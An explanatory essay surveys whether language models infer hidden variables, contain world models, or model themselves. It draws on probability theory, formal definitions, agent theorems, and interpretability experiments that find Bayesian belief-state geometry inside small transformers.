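# Do language models have a model of the world, and of themselves as observers of it?

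## What exactly is being asked?

A large language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that predicts text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train the network by running it on enormous amounts of human writing and slightly adjusting the numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on networks of this kind. These networks can be trained on text alone, and researchers disagree about how much they learn that way about the things the text describes.

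People in that disagreement often conflate three claims. The inference claim is that the network infers hidden variables, which are facts about the process producing the text that the text never states, such as whether a reviewer liked the product. A more precise version adds that these inferences are roughly in line with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The world-model claim is that the network acquired in training a representation of the state of whatever produces the text, and uses it to make predictions. The self-model claim is that the network also represents itself as an observer whose degree of certainty changes as evidence comes in.

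### The dispute so far

The best-known argument for inference and world models comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Text has statistical regularities because people's thoughts, feelings and habits shape what they write, and a network can compress those regularities better if it captures their causes. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quotes another remark in which Sutskever called text "a projection of the world".

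The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey with them. The training data contain only the expressions, so a model can't learn the relation from them. In their thought experiment, a very clever octopus taps the telegraph cable between two stranded islanders, learns to predict their replies, and eventually takes the place of one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the remaining islander is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus fails, because it has never connected the word "stick" to a stick. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and got a useless reply. Today's chatbots answer such questions sensibly, so the objection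 now has to rest on the argument about meaning alone. A year later Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, applied the same reasoning to world models and wrote that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world".

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now runs a company building a different kind of AI, uses "world model" in another sense when he denies that pure language models have one. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. Such a system makes it possible to plan by searching for actions that lead to a desired state, and LeCun says a pure language model cannot do this.

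These positions can be placed on a scale that Mitchell takes from Jacob Andreas of MIT. The scale starts with a look-up table of memorized answers. Next comes a map, such as one of the solar system that shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show their relative positions tomorrow. A simulator can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier. LeCun is asking for something close to a simulator, so a network could have an excellent map and still not meet his standard. Some of the disagreement is therefore about words, but not all of it. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, researchers in language processing split almost evenly on whether any model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

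### From tokens to a prediction

The world-model claim is about the inside of the network, so it requires a description of what is there. Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for readers outside the field. The model splits the text into tokens (Llama-3.1-70B splits "Colosseum" into four) and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. In each layer, a step called attention brings information into each position from earlier positions in the text, but not from later ones. A small network then updates the vector at each position separately.

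Both steps add their result to the vector already there. The running total at a position is called its residual stream, a way of describing the transformer that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). For example, Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

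After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. To write a longer text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Only the last position has access to the whole input. Anything the network has computed about a hidden variable can therefore affect the next token only through the residual stream at that position, so that is a natural place to look for information about the variable.

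### Reading the inside and changing it

Researchers usually test whether a network represents a quantity with a linear probe. They run the network on many texts where that quantity is known, record the residual stream, and fit a weighted sum of its numbers that predicts the quantity. If the weighted sum also works on new texts, the information is present in an easily readable form. *Undercurrent* (2026) notes, however, that a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer off the network, which is the main reason for keeping probes simple. A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use.

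Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show how large that gap can be. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 on harder versions of the task, yet erasing the directions the probe found did not change accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a randomly chosen link. Further experiments indicated that attention does use the depth and distance signals to select positions, so it would be too strong to call them unused. The networks also had only two layers, so the results may not hold for larger models.

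Erasing and blocking are interventions, in which the researcher changes something inside the network and watches the output. In another intervention, patching, the researcher copies in activations from a different run. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If replacing a vector in that run with the corresponding vector from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer to "Paris", then that vector was enough to cause the change. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the residual stream.

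Interventions are better evidence than probes, but they also have weaknesses. Zeroing a component or adding noise to it can push activations outside the range that occurs naturally, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that this can undermine the conclusion. A successful patch shows that a vector matters, but not which of the many things it encodes caused the effect. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) uses a stricter test called causal scrubbing. The researcher states a full hypothesis about the mechanism, swaps activations wherever the hypothesis implies this should make no difference, and checks whether the network still performs.

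### Bayes' rule and the coin

The inference claim needs a standard to hold the network to. Suppose that a text consists of the letters H and T, recording tosses of one coin. The coin's chance of landing heads, θ, is the hidden variable. An observer starts with a prior, the probabilities given to the possible values of θ before any toss, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probabilities after seeing the evidence:

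posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × P(tosses | θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the product for each value of θ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose θ can only be 1/2 (a fair coin) or 1 (a coin with two heads), and both are equally likely before any toss. After one H, the products are 1/4 and 1/2, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. To predict the next toss, the observer averages over the posterior, which gives H a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

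Now let θ lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior, so that no value has a head start. After k heads in n tosses the posterior is proportional to θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k). The chance of heads on the next toss is the average of θ under this posterior, a ratio of two standard integrals:

[(k+1)! (n−k)! / (n+2)!] ÷ [k! (n−k)! / (n+1)!] = (k+1)/(n+2)

Three heads in four tosses thus give an estimate of 4/6, or about 0.67, while the raw frequency is 0.75. The rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record, and its effect shrinks from considerable after four tosses to negligible after four thousand.

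A network that outputs 0.67 at this point behaves like a Bayesian observer with a uniform prior. An output of 0.55 would not refute the inference claim, because an observer who began fairly sure that coins are fair would also stay close to one half. Testing the claim requires knowing the prior, or controlling it by choosing the training data. Even the right output does not show how the network computed it, since a program could apply the formula using only two tallies, without holding any distribution over θ.

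### When a network contains a world model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a definition that experimenters can test. Its main example is a pre-transformer network from 2017, which Alec Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of the network's neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative, and did so as well as the best systems built for that task at the time.

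In the notation of Li and colleagues, W is the world, here the reviewers and their feelings. An observation process α turns W into the input X, the text of the review. The network computes its output Y, a prediction of the next character, in two stages: f₁ takes X to an internal state Z, the activations of the neurons, and f₂ takes Z to Y. A world model is then a space M, here simply positive or negative feeling, with two functions leading into it. One of them, φ, takes the world to its simplified image, as when a person labels the reviewer's mood. The other, g, reads that image off the internal state, here by looking at the one neuron. The definition requires that both routes from the world arrive at the same place:

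φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In words, simplifying the world directly gives the same result as observing it, running the first half of the network on the observation, and reading off the answer. Both φ and g must be simple, because otherwise one could pick any complicated g, call its output a model, and learn nothing about the network. In practice the match is approximate, and a network may combine a partial world model with rules of thumb.

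Even with simple functions, the definition admits trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. They call a world model "learned" if no equally simple function could compute M directly from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain facts about gender and national capitals in roughly linear form, so a probe that finds such facts inside a network may be finding what was in the data. One check is to replace f₁ with a random function and see whether a probe does as well on its output. The sentiment neuron meets the "learned" condition if "equally simple" functions can look at only a single character of the review, but it might not if they can use weighted word counts, since counting "great" and "awful" already gives a fair guess at the reviewer's mood. Because the result depends on which functions count as simple, an experimenter should decide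 that beforehand.

"Emergent" is the same condition applied to the output. If the task were to report sentiment, it would be no surprise to find sentiment inside the network. Radford's network had only to produce characters, and no simple reading of its next-character probabilities gives the reviewer's mood. (The word has nothing to do here with abilities that appear suddenly in training.)

A world model is "causal" if the second half of the network uses it. Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the value of the sentiment neuron, and the network generated negative reviews when the value was 0 and positive ones when it was 1. The neuron doesn't determine which character comes next, so the model is incomplete, but Li and colleagues accept control over one aspect of the output as sufficient. A failed intervention is harder to interpret in a transformer, because several layers may write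 the same information into the residual stream, and changing one of them may not be enough to affect the output.

The coin example shows how much the conditions exclude together. The posterior mean is (k+1)/(n+2), which is the network's output, so it cannot count as emergent. The tallies k and n come from adding up the input, so they are not learned. The spread of the posterior is a better candidate. The prediction is 2/3 both after 3 heads in 4 tosses and after 39 heads in 58, but the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.18 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. The current output does not show that difference, and no simple sum over the input gives it.

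This is a deliberately weak definition. It covers the current state of the world but not the effects of actions, so it is at the level of Andreas's map and well short of what LeCun wants. It also allows for "local" models, which operate only on some kinds of input. Li and colleagues suspect that these are the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system. But the definition is stricter than a test of behaviour. A table listing every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe would predict the board perfectly, yet Li and colleagues would not say that it models the game. Under this definition, the sentence about "any model of the world" in *Stochastic Parrots* becomes an empirical claim, and the sentiment neuron is a small piece of evidence against it. The definition leaves open whether a network has learned meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

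### A forecast and a forecaster

The self-model claim is a separate one. Suppose a weather website gives a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow. The figure expresses uncertainty about the rain, and the program behind it may contain a very good model of the atmosphere, but the program doesn't have to represent itself. A human forecaster with the same charts may also arrive at 70 percent, and in addition have beliefs about their own state of belief: that the estimate is shaky because readings from two stations are missing, that it was 50 percent last night, and that a fall in pressure before dawn would raise it to 90.

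Like the website, every language model outputs probabilities. Finding the spread of the coin's posterior inside a network would show something richer, but the network could still be using that spread only as a fact about the coin and the tosses that helps it predict H and T. The self-model claim requires an internal representation of the network's own uncertainty. In the terms of Li and colleagues, the network's own belief would have to take the place of W. What the network writes about itself can't settle the matter alone, because human writing is full of phrases like "I'm not sure", and a network can put them in the right places by predicting what a person would write there.

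## Why should predicting text require inferring what lies behind it?

Sutskever's claim that predicting text requires understanding what produced it began as an intuition, but part of it follows from basic probability. Training pushes a network towards outputting the true probability of each next token. When a hidden process produces the text, that probability depends on what the text so far reveals about the process.

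### The best possible prediction

Developers train language models to reduce log loss. If a model gave probability q to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log q. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the token and very large if it had almost ruled the token out. Suppose that after a particular text, "wet" follows 80 percent of the time and "dry" 20 percent. A model that gives "wet" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50, using natural logarithms. The average loss rises to 0.59 if the model gives "wet" a probability of 0.6, and to 0.64 if it is overconfident and gives 0.95.

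For a true distribution p and a model's output q, the general rule is:

average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of p. It measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model outputs the true conditional distribution after every text that can occur.

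Now suppose that a process with hidden states s produces the text. The true distribution is then an average over those states:

P(next token | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) × P(next token | s, text)

The factor P(s | text) is the posterior over the hidden states. Whatever its design, an optimal predictor must output the same probabilities as an observer who keeps this posterior, updates it at each token and averages over it to predict the next one.

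### A hidden state that changes

The coin's bias was a hidden variable that never changed, but much of what lies behind a text, such as the topic or who is speaking, changes as the text goes on. The simplest description of such a process is a hidden Markov model. It has a set of hidden states and moves between them at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state has its own probabilities for emitting tokens.

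For example, a weather log might have one word per day, "wet" or "dry". The hidden state is the air pressure, low or high, which the log doesn't record. The pressure stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. The log reads "wet" with probability 0.8 on a low-pressure day and 0.2 on a high-pressure day. An observer who knows these figures starts by giving low pressure a probability of 0.5.

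The first word is "wet". By Bayes' rule, the probability of low pressure rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The pressure may change overnight, so the probability of low pressure on the second day is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The observer can now predict that the second word will be "wet" with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. If it is "wet", the probability of low pressure becomes 0.74 × 0.8 / 0.644, or about 0.92.

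The same two operations work for any number of states. If b(i) is the probability of state i before the update, the new belief state is given by the filtering equation:

b′(j) ∝ P(token | j) × Σᵢ b(i) × P(i → j)

The sum carries the old belief forward one step, and the factor in front of it weights each state by how likely it is to produce the new token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for such belief states inside small transformers. It uses a version in which the process emits a token while moving between states, so each token has its own matrix. The observer multiplies the belief by the new token's matrix and rescales the result to sum to one.

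With the coin, two tallies were enough for the best prediction. In the weather log, the order of the words matters too. After "wet, dry", the probability of low pressure is 0.42 and the probability that the next word is "wet" is 0.46. After "dry, wet", these probabilities are 0.58 and 0.54.

Shai and colleagues point out that prediction is also harder than generation. A program that writes such a log needs to store only the current pressure. Even a predictor that knows every probability in the model must work out from the words alone how likely each state is. A language model therefore has to learn the structure of the process during training, and then infer from each new text what state the process is in.

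### Learning a task from a prompt

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt (the input text), an ability researchers call in-context learning. After the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it gave the highest probability to "Polish". Nobody had trained it specifically to learn from examples.

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) derive in-context learning from the optimal-prediction argument by adding a hidden variable, the latent concept, that stays fixed throughout a document. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which produces the words. In a Wikipedia-style biography, for example, a nationality tends to follow a name, and an occupation tends to come next. To continue documents well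 in training, a network has to infer their concepts. The same inference can identify the concept shared by the examples in a prompt.

Prompts make this inference harder because they join examples in ways that ordinary documents don't. In a real biography, "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between examples supplies misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the inference can still succeed if, for every rival concept, the evidence against it within a single example outweighs the error from the joins. They measure that evidence as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct concept's predictions and the rival's, summed over the example's tokens. Under this condition, the weight of each rival shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, and the top prediction becomes the right one. Longer examples help because each carries more evidence.

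The proof needs strong assumptions. The training data must be a mixture of hidden Markov models, the network must fit their distribution exactly, and the prompt's concept must be among those in the training data. The separator between examples must not strongly favour one concept over another, and the examples must begin roughly as text after a separator normally does. Under the right concept, every hidden state must be able to follow every other. Real text does not meet these conditions. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), describes a later analysis that drops the restrictive assumptions and separates the error from learning across tasks from the error from learning within the current task.

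Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on synthetic documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When the training data contained only one concept, extra examples made no difference. The networks failed on prompts from concepts absent from the training data, as a Bayesian observer would, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero can never gain probability. These results support the account for small networks and artificial data. How closely large models' predictions follow Bayes' rule has to be tested separately.

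### Theorems about agents

Another argument starts from action. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system's outcomes steady, such as a thermostat. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, and concludes that the simplest regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible is a simplified image of the system.

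Conant and Ashby prove something much weaker than their title, that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. If one response is best in every state, a regulator that always gives that response satisfies the theorem but carries no information about the system. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues propose a replacement that covers regulators that cannot see the whole system. They prove that an outside observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs and updating them. But those beliefs may be trivial, and the model is part of the observer's interpretation, not a property of the regulator alone. Neither theorem gives much reason to expect a world model inside a text predictor, and Li and colleagues also doubt that the 1970 theorem is useful for neural networks.

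More recent theorems make stronger assumptions about the agent and reach stronger conclusions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision from partial observations. The agent must still do nearly as well as possible after any of a large set of interventions on its environment. It receives a description of each change but no retraining. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. They prove that, for almost all environments, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. The proof mixes interventions in varying proportions and finds the points at which the agent's best decision changes. The errors in the recovered model shrink to zero as the agent approaches optimal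 performance.

This theorem covers prediction because it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, but low log loss on a fixed body of text does not imply the robustness that the theorem requires. If a disease and a symptom always occur together in certain proportions, a model can learn those proportions perfectly without representing which causes which. Text contains many reports of interventions, such as what happened after a patient took a drug, so a language model faces some of the necessary tests. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of changes would still require some causal knowledge, but they do not prove it.

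Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes in the environment with a variety of goals. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent follows a fixed policy that gives an action for every history and goal. On every goal made up of at most n steps, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that the policy then determines the probability P of every transition, with an error of at most:

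√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With δ = 0.1, n = 101 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.075.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it 70 percent of the time. The agent can aim for the door to open at most r times in ten pushes or more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent picks "more than r" when r is small and switches at around r = 7, so the switching point reveals the probability. The model is recovered from the agent's choices in many such cases, so the agent need not have the whole model in any single internal state. Richens and colleagues also make no claim about how the agent uses the information. Their result is therefore weaker than showing that the agent has a causal world model in the sense of Li and colleagues.

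A language model in training doesn't pursue goals, so this theorem does not apply to it directly. A chatbot that carries out long tasks is closer to the agents in the theorem, but it cannot see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that act at random, though the recovered model is less accurate.

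Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not learn any transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to choose the best action, and many different probabilities can make the same action best. This exemption does not extend to a language model, which has to output the probabilities themselves when it predicts the next token.

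*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this difference precise with agents that bet on what they will observe. An agent that bets on rain whenever rain is more likely than not makes the same bet at 60 percent as at 90, so even perfect betting may not reveal its probabilities. If the agent instead chooses between a bet on rain and a lottery with a known chance of winning, varying that chance reveals them. Log loss has a similar effect in a single step, because only the true probability minimizes it.

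Nayebi also proves that if an agent's memory is the same after two different histories, and the best answer to some bet is clearly opposite in the two cases, the agent must do badly in at least one of them. Of the results for agents, this one is the closest to text prediction, because the bets are about future observations and do not affect the environment. It implies that a language model that predicts well must have different vectors at the end of its residual stream for texts that call for clearly different next-token predictions, though those vectors need not contain a posterior in readable form.

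### What the argument leaves open

The optimal-prediction argument applies only to a model with the lowest possible loss, and it constrains only that model's outputs. A lookup table with the right probabilities for every possible text would also be optimal. No real network could store such a table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of twenty tokens. A network must therefore compress, but it may use shortcuts instead of Bayes' rule.

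In the weather log, a model could come close to the optimal loss using only the last three words, without keeping track of the pressure over longer periods. A model that ignores the past has an average loss of 0.693. Using the last word reduces this to 0.651, the last two words to 0.638 and the last three to 0.633. Overall loss can also be a poor guide to how well a network infers a particular hidden variable. In one comparison by Xie and colleagues, a 12-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on new documents, and an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads one token at a time) had a loss of 1.35. Yet the LSTM got 96 percent of prompts right, compared with 81 percent for the transformer.

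Even an optimal predictor can infer a hidden variable only from its effects on text. Suppose low pressure comes in two forms that are equally wet and last equally long. A predictor could not tell them apart from any log, however long, and doing so would not improve its predictions. More generally, different hidden processes can produce the same distribution of texts, and the optimal predictor is then the same for all of them. The argument therefore supports inference only about those features of the hidden process that affect the distribution of texts.

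The process behind a text also includes its writer. If whoever keeps the weather log writes "wet" every Monday out of habit, the best predictor must allow for the habit as well as the weather. It must also allow for writers' errors. After three paragraphs arguing that the Earth is flat, the most probable fourth paragraph continues the argument. A good predictor therefore has to infer what the writer believes, and facts about the world help only as far as they affect what people write. Even the latent concepts of Xie and colleagues are partly facts about a genre, such as the order in which biographies present their information. Predicting text thus gives a language model a reason to represent people's beliefs and intentions, which Bender and Koller regarded as the other half of meaning. It gives the model less reason to represent the world accurately where writers are wrong about it or don't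 describe it.

### Features that do not help with the next token

The argument also differs from the training of real networks because a belief state bears on the whole future of a text, while each prediction concerns only one token. Shai and colleagues give the example of a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit (0 or 1). After seeing "01", an observer may know that a random digit comes next and then a 0. An observer who has seen no digits doesn't know where the process is in its cycle. Both should give the next digit equal chances of being 0 or 1, but their predictions for the digit after that differ. Since a transformer has access to all the earlier tokens at every position, it could postpone working out its place in the cycle until a prediction depends on it.

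Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why networks learn features that seem useless for predicting the next token. They call a feature useless at a position if an optimal predictor could predict the next token without it. They divide the gradient, the signal by which training adjusts the network's parameters, into three parts. Direct learning comes from the loss on the next token. Pre-caching comes from the losses on later tokens, because attention at later positions can use what the network computed earlier. Circuit sharing arises because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation that helps at some positions also runs at others.

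Rofin and colleagues tested the role of pre-caching with "myopic" training, which stops the loss on later tokens from affecting what the network computes at earlier positions. In one toy task, the network reads ten random letters and must then produce the letter that most often followed an "A". A natural solution is to mark each letter that comes after an "A", but this doesn't help predict the random letters themselves. Ordinary two-layer networks got the first answer right 99 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for myopic ones. On simple children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, yet probes could still read parts of speech and other grammatical features about as well as they could after ordinary training. The network could apparently learn simple grammar from the next token alone, but not everything it needed to predict the stories.

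They also trained a six-layer transformer on random games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and capture their opponent's. Its only input was the sequence of moves. Many squares make no difference to which moves are legal next, so representing them at that point doesn't help predict the next move. A myopic version of the network represented the board much less well than the ordinary one. But this was a single run of a small model, and the myopic network also learned the game less well overall, so the comparison alone cannot establish why it represented the board less well.

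In a second analysis, Rofin and colleagues repeated the ordinary training run step by step and measured how much each part of the gradient contributed to the final representation of the board. For squares that affected the next legal moves, direct learning made a clear contribution. For the other squares, its effect was indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both helped. Probes could read those other squares too, so the network represented more of the board than its next prediction required. But the probes read them less accurately than the squares that affected the next legal moves, and the gap widened in the deeper layers.

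## Do small transformers carry the Bayesian posterior inside them?

Nobody can calculate the true posterior for ordinary English, but researchers who design the process that generates a text can calculate what an ideal observer would believe after each token. They can then look for those probabilities inside a network. The networks in these experiments are small, and most of the text is strings of arbitrary symbols.

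### A fractal in a triangle

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per position on strings from a hidden Markov model called Mess3. The process has three hidden states, a, b and c, and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the matching letter with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. The output has runs of one letter with occasional interruptions, and an observer can't tell at once whether an interruption means the state has changed.

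A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty about a, b or c, and at the centre each state has a probability of one third. An observer starts at the centre. After the observer sees a C, the probability of c is 0.85, and a second C raises it to 0.97. If the second letter is an A instead, the probabilities become 0.59 for a, 0.05 for b and 0.36 for c.

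Repeating these updates produces a fractal, as John Wentworth and David Lorell explain in a blog post, *Why would belief states have a fractal structure*. Each letter has its own update rule, which takes any point in the triangle to a new point. The rule for C squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted one that leans towards the c corner, and the rules for A and B do the same for their corners. Every belief results from applying the three rules in the order the letters arrived. The set of possible beliefs is therefore made up of three distorted copies of itself, each made up of three smaller copies, and so on. This shape comes from the updating, since, as Simplex (2025), Shai's research organization, points out, neither the strings of letters nor the three-state process has it.

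To look for the fractal, Shai and colleagues ran the trained network on every possible input. They then used regression to fit a linear probe that predicts the correct belief, as given by the filtering equation, from the residual stream after the last layer. When they plotted the probe's outputs in the triangle, the fractal appeared, slightly blurred.

To check that the regression had not learned the task itself, Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. The regression then placed every point at the centre of the triangle. In another control, a regression fitted to 20 percent of the inputs placed the other 80 percent about as accurately as one fitted to all of them. The fractal was missing early in training and became sharper as the network's predictions improved.

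### Beliefs or next-token predictions?

Wentworth and Lorell admire the result but point out that the fractal is "baked into" any roughly Bayesian system that tracks the hidden state. They are right that finding it in the residual stream means only that the probabilities of the three states are represented there linearly. But the fractal's detail rules out some simpler possibilities. A network that stored only its best guess about the state would produce three points, and one that stored only the last two letters would produce nine.

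Mess3 has a more serious weakness as a test. *Towards understanding the representation of belief state*, another blog post, shows that the belief and the next-token prediction carry the same information in this process. With the figures above, the probability that the next letter is an A is 0.114 + 0.659 × P(a), and the same formula holds for the other letters. A network that computes the next-letter probabilities therefore also has the belief, up to a change of scale. In the terms of Li and colleagues, the belief is not emergent, because it is a simple function of the output.

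Shai and colleagues used a second process to separate the two. It repeats a cycle of three bits. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. As in the 0, 1, random pattern, different beliefs can lead to the same next-token prediction. Whether the first bit is 0 or 1, the second is equally likely to be either, but the third will match the second if the first was 0 and differ from it if the first was 1.

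This process has 36 possible belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. A regression on all the layers together recovered the full geometry of these states, which no single layer contained. The arrangement of the activations matched that of the beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the next-token predictions. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains, so 1 is perfect.) The last layer can lose distinctions that don't affect the next token, because later positions can still get them from earlier layers through attention.

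Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, which predicts the three-bit process perfectly but does not encode the beliefs linearly. The linear encoding in the ordinarily trained transformer is therefore a separate finding, since optimal prediction doesn't require it.

None of this shows that the network uses the information the probe reads. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether the network performs Bayesian updating. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which reuses their Mess3 network, notes that they never tested the probe's directions causally, and argues that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights favour features that fail under intervention. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which the extracted states must follow one another with the right probabilities, and changing one must have the specific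 effect on the prediction that the theory implies.

### How attention builds the posterior

Another way to find out whether the network tracks beliefs is to study how it computes them. The filtering equation starts each update from the previous belief, whereas a single attention layer can only add up contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what belief updating would look like under that restriction:

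belief at position d ≈ π + Σₛ [P(state at d | token at s) − π]

Here π is the belief before any evidence, one third for each state in Mess3. Each bracket is the correction to π if that token were the only evidence. Older tokens matter less, because the state may have changed since. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the correction from a token n places back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ. With x = 0.15, this is 0.55 for the previous token, 0.30 for the one before it and 0.17 for the one before that.

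Piotrowski and colleagues found nearly this computation in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. Attention weights declined with distance at the predicted rate and hardly depended on the letters. The vectors that attention carried forward formed three clusters, one for each letter, and pointed towards the corners of a triangle.

Adding corrections differs from applying Bayes' rule because it treats each token as if it were the only evidence. In the version with x = 0.15, each state emits its own letter with probability 0.6. After a long run of Cs, the formula gives state c a probability of 0.93, while the correct posterior is 0.82. As the formula predicts, the fractal in the residual stream just after attention differed from the true one. The small network in the second half of the layer then reshaped it to approximately match the true fractal. Piotrowski and colleagues do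 not have a full mathematical description of that step.

The formula also predicts when a network with only one attention head will fail (a layer can have several heads, working in parallel). If x is greater than 1/3, the process tends to leave its current state, and 1 − 3x is negative. A C is then evidence against c at the next step and for c at the step after that. One head cannot produce these alternating signs because attention weights can't be negative. In the experiments, networks with one head predicted worse and captured only part of the belief geometry. Networks with two heads solved the problem by using one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones.

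This is better evidence than a probe alone, because the theory accounts for the attention pattern and the vectors as well as the final picture. But the analysis covers only one family of processes and a single layer. In real text, attention depends heavily on what the tokens are, not just on how far back they are.

### Several hidden variables at once

Mess3 has only one hidden variable, but an ordinary text may depend on several, such as the topic, the speaker and the mood. The size of a joint belief about them grows quickly with the number of variables. Five variables with three values each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a joint belief takes 242 numbers (the last follows because the probabilities sum to 1). If the variables are independent given the text, five separate beliefs contain the same information in only ten numbers, two for each variable.

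Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns a separate belief about each of several processes or one joint belief about all of them. They ran five processes in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3, and combined the five outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing about a token such as number 347 shows that it has five parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the residual stream. Separate beliefs would need 10 dimensions, and a joint belief would need 135. The dimensions for each process were also nearly perpendicular to those for the others. The result was similar in a network with 480 numbers per position, which had ample room for the joint belief.

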